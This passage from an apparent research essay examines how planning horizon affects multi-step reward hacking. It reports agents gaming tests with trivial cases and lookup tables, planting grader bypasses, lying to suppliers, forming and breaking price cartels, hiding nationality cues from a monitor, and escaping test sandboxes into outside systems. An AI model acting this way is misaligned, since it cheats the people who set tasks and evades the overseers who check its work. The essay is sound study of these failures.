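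More recent planners show the same trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead before each action. With the same trained model and only the planning horizon varied, performance on all four tasks was best at 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual setting of 6, because errors in the model's predictions accumulate over a longer plan.

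When an agent's model is accurate, how much reward it loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify several features that limit this loss. Some are properties of the rewards alone, and others concern how actions change the situation. An honest agent may therefore lose little from a short horizon in one task and a great deal in another.

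These studies measured reward on tasks without known exploits, but errors in an agent's model should spoil a long exploit just as they spoil a long honest plan. An agent might wrongly predict that the camera can see past the box, or spend many steps preparing an exploit that doesn't work. Any protection from these errors is temporary, since the best planning depth increases as the model improves. It also applies only to agents that plan with a model. Armstrong points out that a robot without one could learn to block the camera by trial and error, knowing nothing about the overseer.

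## Multi-step exploits found by game-playing agents

Camera Dropbox's designers built a multi-step exploit into it. Agents have also found multi-step exploits that designers had not planned, in an arcade game and in a physics simulation, and language models running simulated businesses have made moves with a similar structure. These cases support the importance of Premise 1, which would matter little if such exploits existed only in worlds built to contain them.

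### Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level while being chased by enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents to play it with an evolution strategy. In each round, the method makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, has each copy play one game, and builds the next network from the 50 best scorers. The method uses only the total score from each game, so it has no discount factor. A game could last up to 25,000 steps, and the researchers let it continue after a lost life to allow strategies that span several lives. Each training run used 400 processors for 10 hours, and the longest runs went through thousands of rounds.

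One of the trained agents collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the platform. The enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life, but the kill earns enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeats the process.

The exploit appears to pass the removal test, although nobody reran the game with a step changed. If the agent jumps with no enemy nearby, it loses a life and gains nothing. If it lets the enemy come close but doesn't jump, it gets no kill. Repeating the cycle doesn't make the exploit longer, because each cycle earns points separately, as each lap did for a boat-racing agent that circled for points.

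The trick is weaker evidence about horizons, because the enemy follows the agent straight over the edge. Even a fairly short horizon would include the points for the kill and leave out most of the future points lost with the life. A long horizon matters mainly for the extra life, which is valuable only if training counts the points the agent earns with it. The trick breaks no rule of the game, but a designer who wanted an agent to complete levels would not want one that plays this way.

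A second agent found a bug after finishing the first level. It jumps around in what looks like a random way, and the game doesn't advance. Instead, the platforms blink and the score climbs to almost a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know what triggers the bug, and the same network failed to trigger it in 22 of 30 test games. It might take a long sequence of jumps or a single well-timed one, so it can't count as a confirmed multi-step exploit.

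Scoring whole games did not give these agents general foresight. In Seaquest, most runs produced an agent that dives to the bottom of the sea, shoots left and right, and soon runs out of oxygen and dies. A long horizon can make an exploit worthwhile, but the search still has to find it. On Q*bert, a different evolution strategy that also scored whole games averaged at most 12,775 points in any of its three runs, compared with 263,242 for the run that found the bug.

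### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek agents are a better test because their setup steps take longer and earn nothing. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that agents can move and lock in place. At each step, hiders earn 1 if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite reward. An episode lasts 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers cannot move and neither team earns anything.

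The agents learned by playing against each other, using a standard policy-gradient method with γ = 0.998. By the rule of thumb that is a horizon of 500 steps, about twice the length of the episode, and a reward at the last step keeps about 62% of its weight at the first. New strategies appeared in stages, each one a response to the other team's latest:

| Episodes of training | New strategy |
| --- | --- |
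| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers drag ramps to the forts and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" into the forts on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

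Surfing depends on a flaw in the simulation that lets an agent move itself whether or not it is standing on the ground. If the agent is holding the box underneath it, the box moves too. In one recorded episode, a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, gets onto the box, rides it to the edge of the fort and jumps inside. The seeker receives a reward of −1 at every step until it can see a hider, just as it would if it stood still.

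The last row of the table is close to a removal test. If the hiders lock all the boxes, a seeker has nothing to bring to the ramp and stays outside the fort. Teams of one or two hiders often run out of time before locking everything, which probably explains why the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned this defence.

Baker and colleagues also clearly did not intend surfing. They had expected the ramp defence to be the final stage, and they list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent. Surfing is the clearest case from before 2025 of a multi-step exploit that nobody had deliberately built into the environment.

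Legitimate strategies can also take several steps to earn a reward. A hider that builds a fort spends the preparation phase on work that earns nothing until later. Whatever lets training find long exploits also lets it find long plans that the designers want, and in this case forts appeared about 355 million episodes before surfing.

Some strategies are hard to classify. In a variant of the game, seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The researchers hoped the hiders would build large forts around the food. After about 70 billion steps of training, the hiders instead learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, and then wall them in with boxes. Both steps are necessary, because the seekers could walk around a few boxes in the open or out of an unblocked corner. This wasn't what the researchers had hoped for, but the rules allowed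 it, and they describe it with more admiration than regret.

These experiments support premise 1, that such exploits exist, but none of them varied the discount factor, so they don't show whether a shorter horizon would have prevented the exploits. Other conditions did matter. When the researchers removed the interior walls and fixed the starting positions and team sizes, only two stages appeared.

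### Simulated businesses

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, a language model gets $500 and a vending machine, and runs the business for a simulated year by email and with software tools. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs tells the model that only its final bank balance counts. The company tests finished models and does not train them on the game, so there is no discount factor to report. Any long exploit has to come from the model's own planning or from habits it acquired in earlier training. In the original benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2025), performance often deteriorated over long runs, which made elaborate schemes difficult.

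Newer models stay coherent for the whole year, but much of their recorded misconduct is short. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It falsely told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused, and the competitor matched that price. The lie took only one email, and the orders and sales that followed were ordinary business, so this is a single-step exploit. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. It could follow that plan for months, but each shipment it keeps is a separate gain.

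Actions taken months apart can look like parts of one plan even when they are unrelated. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. The denial may have protected the model's reputation, but the competitors had already overpaid. The same model sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup. If its bad advice had caused their shortages, the advice and the sales together would be a multi-step exploit. But late deliveries can also leave a vending machine empty, so the two acts alone don't show that the advice caused the shortages.

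The best candidate comes from the Arena version of the benchmark, in which several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to agree on a minimum price. According to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle and the agreed minimum was $2.15. As soon as the others accepted, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

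Suppose three machines sell 300 bottles in total, and customers always choose the cheapest. If everyone keeps the agreement, each machine sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and makes $65. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 300 at a profit of 64 cents and makes $192. Without the agreement, competitors would probably have charged less, and Sol would have had to undercut those lower prices. Sol therefore had to both make the agreement and break it to earn the $192, so the sequence passes the removal test.

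The speed of the price cut suggests, but doesn't prove, that Sol planned the breach when it proposed the deal. The agreement was worth $65 even if Sol kept it, so Sol could have proposed it in good faith and found only afterwards that undercutting by a cent would win every customer. The record of prices would be the same. In hide-and-seek, moving a box to a ramp is useful only for what it makes possible later, whereas here the setup step was profitable by itself.

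The gain was also brief, because Opus 5 soon matched the $2.14. Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. TechFeed puts the final balances at about $7,400 for Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke truces too.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By a similar standard, an exploit would count as planned only if the model mentioned the payoff in its reasoning before taking the setup step. One case in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) comes close. Claude Fable 5 considered supplying a competitor with stock so that it could later dictate his prices, and wrote that it could profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply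 chain". This is evidence of a plan, but not that the plan worked. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models did use control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Fable 5's price-fixing, by contrast, looks opportunistic. Early in one run, it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal. Later, when competitors were selling at very low prices, it considered proposing an agreement it could present as "market stabilization". A model carrying out a scheme from the first day would have had no reason to reject the idea in its private reasoning.

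Andon Labs reports the lies and cartels as misconduct, although a model could reasonably treat the setup as a game: it is told to maximise a bank balance, its suppliers may cheat it, and its competitors can trade and cooperate. Fable 5 wrote that it might skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". But a company that gave a model a real business would not want it to form illegal cartels, even profitable ones. Undercutting a cartel is different, because competition law is meant to encourage it. Opus 5 itself wrote to Sol that the price cut was competitive and not fraudulent. Sol's objectionable acts were proposing to fix prices and, if it never meant to keep its promise, making it.

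Models could score well without cheating. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs never saw lie, had the highest average balance, at $15,515, while Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and made $9,235. The two models differ in much besides honesty, so this doesn't show that lying is unprofitable, but it does make it risky to attribute a high balance to misconduct found in the record. *AutoVend* (2026), which lists newer benchmarks covering online shops and a supermarket, makes the related point that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Some of the newer evaluations trace gains and losses to particular actions, which is the information needed for a removal test.

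### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that trust is very important in the game because players negotiate in private and their agreements are not binding. A player can keep promises for several turns, wait until a neighbour leaves a border undefended, and then attack. The attack depends on the earlier honesty, because a neighbour who expected betrayal would have kept troops at home.

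*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. The models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player's move or to join an attack, kept defensive and neutrality promises more often, and betrayed immediate neighbours more than distant players. The paper describes this behaviour as showing sophisticated betrayal timing and long-term planning.

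The rates alone don't establish that. A player who breaks most promises of support builds little trust to exploit later. Some of the breaches may also have happened because a model changed its plan or lost track of what it had agreed. Players may betray neighbours simply because neighbours are the ones they can attack.

Better evidence would come from comparing what a player says with what it intends at that moment. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) does something similar with CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent. When another player proposes a set of moves and CICERO predicts different ones, the mismatch may indicate deception. This could help show that an offer was insincere when the player made it, but not that several earlier turns of honest cooperation were preparation for a betrayal. The paper also cites previous work finding that players' language changes before a betrayal. This suggests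 that some betrayals are planned, although the language might also change because the friendship is deteriorating.

Even a perfectly planned betrayal in Diplomacy would not be reward hacking, because the rules deliberately leave agreements unenforced and players expect to be deceived. A developer who wants a model to be honest even in games might still object, but that objection concerns the model's character rather than a flaw in the game's reward.

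### Practice outside games

Box surfing shows that training can find a long exploit nobody intended, but finding it took about 380 million episodes, or 91 billion steps. A simulator makes that many attempts practical. The first 132 million episodes took 34 hours, and each failed attempt was followed by a fresh arena and opponents that did not retaliate for it.

Few other settings allow this much trial and error. One simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so 380 million simulated years would cost about $40 billion. Real businesses are slower still, and nobody can reset them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models run real companies with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of the 15 businesses started with $1,000 and that all of them lost money. An agent that had to learn a long exploit by trial and error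 in a real business would run out of money, and probably of willing customers, long before it succeeded.

Language models may not need that much practice. Sol did not need millions of random attempts to find its price agreement, because people have written at length about cartels and how their members cheat. A model that already knows how a scheme works might try it in its first few episodes, and training would then only have to reinforce it.

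## Language models trained on two-step tasks

In two experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model on two-step episodes in which it had to find an exploit through its own attempts. They trained some agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with the rewards from both steps, and others with one-step training, which credits each step only with its own reward. Both groups started from the same model and had the same prompts and reward for each step. The only difference was that for one-step training, the researchers split each recorded episode in two before updating the model.

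The experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024 that current models far surpass. Farquhar and colleagues designed the tasks so that exploits would appear with simple training and be easy to see. In the discussion under their blog post, they explain that they had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get multi-step training to work on language models at all. The experiments show what a longer horizon can do under controlled conditions, but they don't measure how often current systems learn exploits.

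### Easy tests

The first task has the same structure as the prime-number example. The agent reads a short Python problem and writes ten tests, then sees the problem again with those tests and writes a function. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation.

A frozen copy of the same model grades the tests. A test scores 1 if its input is allowed and its expected answer is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the main part of the test reward, which does not depend on how much of the problem the tests cover. The code reward is the share of the agent's own tests that the function passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The test reward has a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

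The researchers checked how good the functions really were by running them on 10 to 20 separate tests per problem. They repeated each kind of training ten times. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than one-step training, but its functions did badly on the separate tests, while those from one-step training were much better.

At first, the agents made obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better code. By about step 500, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote ten identical tests, each using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and a function that returned its input unchanged. The one-step agent called Python's built-in sorting function. Later, the ordinary agents switched to functions that returned a constant.

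The length penalty explains why an agent would cheat on a problem this easy. Leaving out the sorting saves eight characters, which reduces the penalty by 0.016. On a harder problem, the saving can be much larger. A correct function of 300 characters that passes every test scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while a 35-character function that returns a constant scores 0.93 if the tests are trivial. The penalty therefore created some of the incentive for easy tests, and the exploit might have been weaker without it.

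The same penalty on code length discouraged hard-coding the expected answers, the single-step exploit that one-step training cannot prevent. An agent did this in some cases, but the strategy didn't earn the most reward because a separate branch for every test makes the code long. One-step training might have looked worse if the reward had ignored length.

One-step agents also had a slight reason to write easy tests, because they were less likely to get the answers wrong. In the task of capitalising the first and last letters of words, the one-step agent still didn't end up writing trivial tests. Its tests included whole sentences, and it got one of those answers wrong. The researchers confirmed that both kinds of agent tried the exploit during training, so the one-step agents did not avoid it merely because they never came across it.

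Every prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Google had already trained Gemini heavily on similar problems, so without this prompt the agents would have had little to learn. Both groups got the prompt, so it cannot explain the difference between them by itself. But it may have made the exploit more common, since a model asked for an incorrect solution is presumably more likely to try a useless function. Farquhar and colleagues believe the prompt affected exploration in subtle ways, and they report that agents given ordinary training also learned the exploit without it. In some early versions of the task, however, the model tried to cheat so rarely that even ordinary training produced honest agents.

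Developers now use training methods that resemble this task. *Code-A1* (2026) describes systems in which one model learns by writing both programs and tests, and others in which the reward is the pass rate on machine-written tests. Developers commonly filter such tests by running a stronger model's solution on them. That should catch tests with wrong answers, but not correct tests that are too easy.

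### Loan decisions

In the loan task, the most useful information is the applicant's nationality, which the designers don't want the agent to use. The researchers generated applications for a $5,000 loan and marked each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if not. They then reversed a random 30% of these labels. After that, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Comparing income with expenses therefore gives the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it every time.

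The agent makes each decision from its own summary, earning 1 point if it is correct and losing 1 if it is wrong. The best average score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without using nationality, compared with 1 for an agent that uses it. A monitor, again a frozen copy of the model, rates each summary from 0 to 10 for direct and indirect references to nationality, and the agent loses up to 1 point depending on the rating. The summary prompt asks only for the factors most relevant to a good decision, so only the penalty discourages the agent from including nationality in the summary.

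The researchers trained five agents of each kind. Those with ordinary training scored close to 1, and those with one-step training scored about 0.4. The monitor rarely flagged either kind, and penalties were below 0.002.

To check that nationality was behind the high scores, the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities and left everything else the same, including the correct answer. The reward of an agent that decided purely by nationality would fall from 1 to −1. The one-step agents' reward barely changed, while the ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply. The ordinary agents' summaries made the same finances sound reassuring for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one.

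The one-step agents would also have earned more in the second step by using nationality. But the monitor gave neutral and slanted summaries the same score, so training did not reward slanting them, and the agents no longer had the nationality information when they made the decision.

A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agents to hide what they were doing. The researchers got the sign of the monitor's score wrong and rewarded agents for mentioning nationality, yet the results hardly changed. Naming the nationality openly would have earned up to 1 extra point and made the decision easy, but the ordinary agents still left it out and hinted at it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Training can strengthen only behavior that an agent tries, and these agents apparently seldom tried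 naming the nationality.

*Do models say what they learn?*, a follow-up by other researchers, found similar behaviour with no monitor. They trained a different model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on loan applications where the correct answer was to accept Canadians and reject Americans. After training, its recommendations matched this rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality, mostly when restating the applicant's details, in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training.

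The follow-up's model wrote its reasoning and its recommendation in a single response, so the task had only one step. The recommendation still depended mostly on the written reasoning. When the researchers kept the reasoning but changed the nationality in the application, about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. One-step training can reinforce slanted reasoning if the decision comes in the same response. It prevented this in the original task because the summary and the decision earned separate rewards.

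### From a one-step exploit to a two-step one

Swapping the nationality shows that the agent uses it, but not whether the exploit depends on both steps. Comparing the agent with a frozen decision-maker helps answer that question. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, because a discouraging summary makes almost any reader more likely to reject the loan. By the end of training, it received about half as much reward as the agent, and the summaries were less useful to it than they had been early on.

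The exploit had changed by the end of training. As a rough estimate, if the agent scores close to 1, the frozen reader scores about 0.5, and an honest agent can reach 0.4, then most of the final gain over honest behaviour depended on an agent that had learned both to write the hints and to read them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore call the early exploit single-step and the later one multi-step. Early in training, only the summary was undesired, and the decision was the one an ordinary reader would have drawn from it. The exploit changed category during training, although the task and its rewards stayed the same. The early version may have led to the later one.

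One-step training removes the incentive for both versions of the exploit, because the reward for a slanted summary arrives one step later. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence that a longer horizon can lead to exploits, but only the later part of training shows that it can lead to multi-step exploits. The early version also shows that freezing the reader does not prevent the exploit, which is why it came back when the researchers based approval on simulated outcomes.

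### Other comparisons of training horizon

In a third comparison, Farquhar and colleagues did not find the difference they expected. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a limit price for every auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and what it paid. The researchers guaranteed each agent the higher limit in half of the auctions.

Suppose the limits are 10 and 6. If both agents bid up to their limits, the one with the higher limit wins at about 6 and earns about 4. If the other agent gives way immediately, the winner pays a penny and earns almost 10. Giving way benefits the agent with the lower limit only if the winner gives way to it in a later auction. Agents trained on one auction at a time had no reason to give way, and they learned to bid up to their limits.

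The researchers expected ordinary training over the whole series to teach the agents to take turns. The agents tried this, sometimes signalling their limits to each other through comments or opening bids, and their rewards jumped, but they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits. The researchers attribute this to the training setup, in which two agents were learning at once and episodes were much longer than in the other tasks.

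Few other researchers have varied the horizon when training language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step exploits as future work. Heath reproduced Camera Dropbox but neither of the language-model tasks. An exact rerun would be difficult outside Google because the training procedure includes proprietary details and the team said it could not release the loan dataset directly.

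*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) comes closest to an independent comparison. It trains a chatbot against a reward model, which scores replies in place of human judges. In one version, the chatbot writes a single reply to an existing conversation. In the other, it holds a whole conversation with a simulated user, and its reward is the average score of its replies. In both versions, the reward model's scores kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation first improved and then declined. Some exploits also appeared in both, such as asking several questions in one reply.

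Longer episodes therefore did not prevent reward hacking, and there is little sign that they made it more elaborate. But this is a weak test of the horizon argument. The reward model scored every reply, so simple exploits earned high reward in both versions and longer ones were largely unnecessary. Adding the simulated user was also a separate change, so it is hard to attribute any difference to the horizon alone.

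Adding up rewards over a long episode can also encourage an agent to prolong it. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) describes a coding agent that earned small rewards for correctly formatted actions and for using its tools, and a reward for the final result. In one setup, the final-result reward stayed negative throughout training, while the small rewards were easy to collect. The agent repeated the same search command until it reached the turn limit. Each call earned its own reward, so this is a repeated single-step exploit that one-step training could also reinforce. But when training adds up the rewards, an agent that finishes early also gives up whatever it could have collected in the remaining turns.

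## Coding agents on long tasks

Coding agents can now take thousands of steps on a single project, which allows much longer exploits than a two-step task does. Several groups have measured how often these agents cheat. They tested finished models and did not vary the optimisation horizon, so their results can't show that a longer horizon causes more exploits. But the results give some indication of whether cheating on long tasks is planned.

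### Larger programs and larger gaps

*SpecBench*, a benchmark from May 2026, gives an agent a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A second, hidden set combines those features in ways the specification already requires. A reference program passes both sets, so an agent that builds what the specification describes should pass both too. The benchmark measures reward hacking as a gap:

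gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The database program that passed only 35% of the hidden tests therefore has a gap of 65 percentage points. A small gap doesn't guarantee good work, because a program that passes no tests at all has a gap of zero.

The 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Larger programs tend to have larger gaps. The benchmark's headline result is that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. At that rate, going from the parser to the kernel adds about 50 points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

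The number of tests may explain part of the trend. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average, and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although their reference programs are about nine times as long. The small tasks therefore have about ten visible tests per thousand lines and the large ones about one, so an agent building a large program gets far less feedback on each part. Some hidden test sets are also small. The SQL database task has 11 hidden tests, so each test changes the gap by 9 points.

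Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but the weaker models did worse on the hidden ones, so their gaps were larger. If long-range planning caused the gaps, one would expect the most capable models to have the largest. A model that can't get the parts of a database to work together will produce a large gap without planning anything. This doesn't rule out planned exploits in individual runs, but when the researchers inspected the programs by hand, they found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the agent had built features that didn't work together or had missed unusual cases.

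The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had failed to integrate the parts only because no visible test rewarded it, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The missing reward therefore explains some of the gaps, while others probably reflect how hard the work was.

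The fake C compiler, which looked up saved answers, was an exploit, but the agent was only partly responsible for its selection. A separate search program ran the agent repeatedly and chose which version to keep. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the lookup table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. A process that only compares scores can therefore select an exploit without planning ahead.

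Large programs don't always have large gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler's gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents working alone on the same task. Almost all of it came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, which its original test suite didn't check for. The comparison favours this compiler somewhat, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that suite.

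### Attempts to get past the grader

The agents in *SWE-Marathon* (June 2026) more often attacked the grader itself. The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, in another programming language. Human experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task, and agents get 2 to 10. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and agent software, with five attempts per task, for 1,300 runs.

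A language model helped score each run for suspicious behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marked the first action that looked like part of an exploit, such as reading a solution file. A score of 0.85 meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the grader. By these thresholds, 13.8% of runs contained an exploit attempt, and in 10.2% the agent submitted a bypass. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 bypasses, so none earned a reward. These rates are lower bounds, because an exploit that left no trace would look like honest work to both the grader and the reviewing model.

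On the same 20 tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5% (one run). MiniMax M2.7 submitted none in 100 runs. Task length can't explain these differences, because every model faced the same tasks. Difficulty alone can't explain them either, because Opus 4.7 rarely cheated even though it failed most of the time. No combination of model and agent software solved more than 30% of the tasks.

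One run of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Kubernetes task shows clear foresight. After about 25 steps, the agent concluded that it couldn't complete the task honestly. It then planted something in its submission that would act only when the grader ran the tests. In its reasoning, the agent worked out the order of the grader's steps and why the grader's checks would miss the change. One of the benchmark's safeguards detected the tampering, and the run received no reward.

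The plan had two parts, and the grader's rules required both for a pass. If the agent made the two changes in separate steps, the plan passes the removal test and counts as a multi-step exploit. If it made them in a single edit, this was one undesired action with a delayed payoff.

Other agents cheated only after a long period of honest work, so their exploits were much shorter than their runs. A GPT-5.5 agent building a C compiler worked for about 513 steps before it started writing outputs to match the visible tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash, building an interpreter for the WebAssembly code format, was past step 1,500 when it decided to recognise the test cases instead of checking programs properly.

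Exploit attempts also often used fewer tokens than honest runs on the same task, between 5% and 45% as many. In Armstrong's grid world, the exploit needed nearly three times the planning depth of the intended behaviour, so a designer could choose a horizon long enough for the intended behaviour but too short for the exploit. When the exploit is the shorter route, a horizon long enough for the honest work will usually be long enough for the exploit too.

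Reward hacking also varied with the type of task. In an analysis of failed runs, it accounted for 25 of 61 failures on a task to rebuild a Java programming tool, but none of 61 on a task to match up protein networks. The Java task compares the agent's work with an existing program, which gives the agent more to copy or probe. The protein task has no visible tests.

Shorter tasks have weak graders too. *SWE-Marathon* cites a finding from Terminal Wrench, a collection of tasks with exploitable graders, that agents could cheat the grader in over 15% of tasks across five command-line benchmarks. According to *SpecBench*, the collection contains 331 such tasks and 3,632 recorded exploits. On Terminal-Bench, one of the harder command-line benchmarks, the best agents finish most tasks within an hour. Agents also evaded graders on FrontierSWE, where tasks take them several hours, and fetched the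 original software they were supposed to rebuild.

### Current cheating rates

The UK AI Security Institute gives models cybersecurity challenges with rules about what they may attack and how. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with attempts in 67 of 475 runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

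The most recent figures are from December 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

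| Evaluation | Tasks | What it counts | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *SWE-Marathon*, June 2026 | Software projects with limits of 2 to 10 hours | Runs that submitted a bypass | 0% to 26% |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity challenges | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Ordinary agent tasks | Runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

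GPT-5.5's 26% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% come from tests that are too different to show that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan task in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as cheating, but deleting a file has little in common with planting something for a grader to run. Still, the results show that cheating can be very common on ordinary tasks and that some current models rarely do it.

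The measured rate of cheating also depends on how the evaluator detects it. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds known opportunities to cheat into each task, so that a program can check whether the agent used them. This should make rates easier to compare across models, although the check covers only exploits that the designers planted.

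Cheating can distort estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives Sol's time horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. A researcher who used the higher figure would overestimate how long a task Sol can complete without cheating.

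### Unsolved tasks and persistence

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on a cybersecurity benchmark when they got out of their test environment. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

OpenAI's later technical report examined why the agents had been so persistent. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had said that some might be impossible. During the evaluation, agents exchanged messages through an improvised message board. Those 198 tasks made up about 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there.

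In AISI's starkest case of cheating, the task was again impossible, this time because of a configuration error. The model kept looking for a way to complete it and eventually tried to gain access to the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

In the earlier example of a short honest route and a longer exploit, the exploit was worth more only when γ exceeded about 0.908. If the task is impossible to complete honestly, the exploit is worth more at every γ above 0. A discounting optimiser could then prefer the exploit even with a much shorter horizon, so a rise in cheating on impossible tasks doesn't by itself indicate that agents are looking further ahead.

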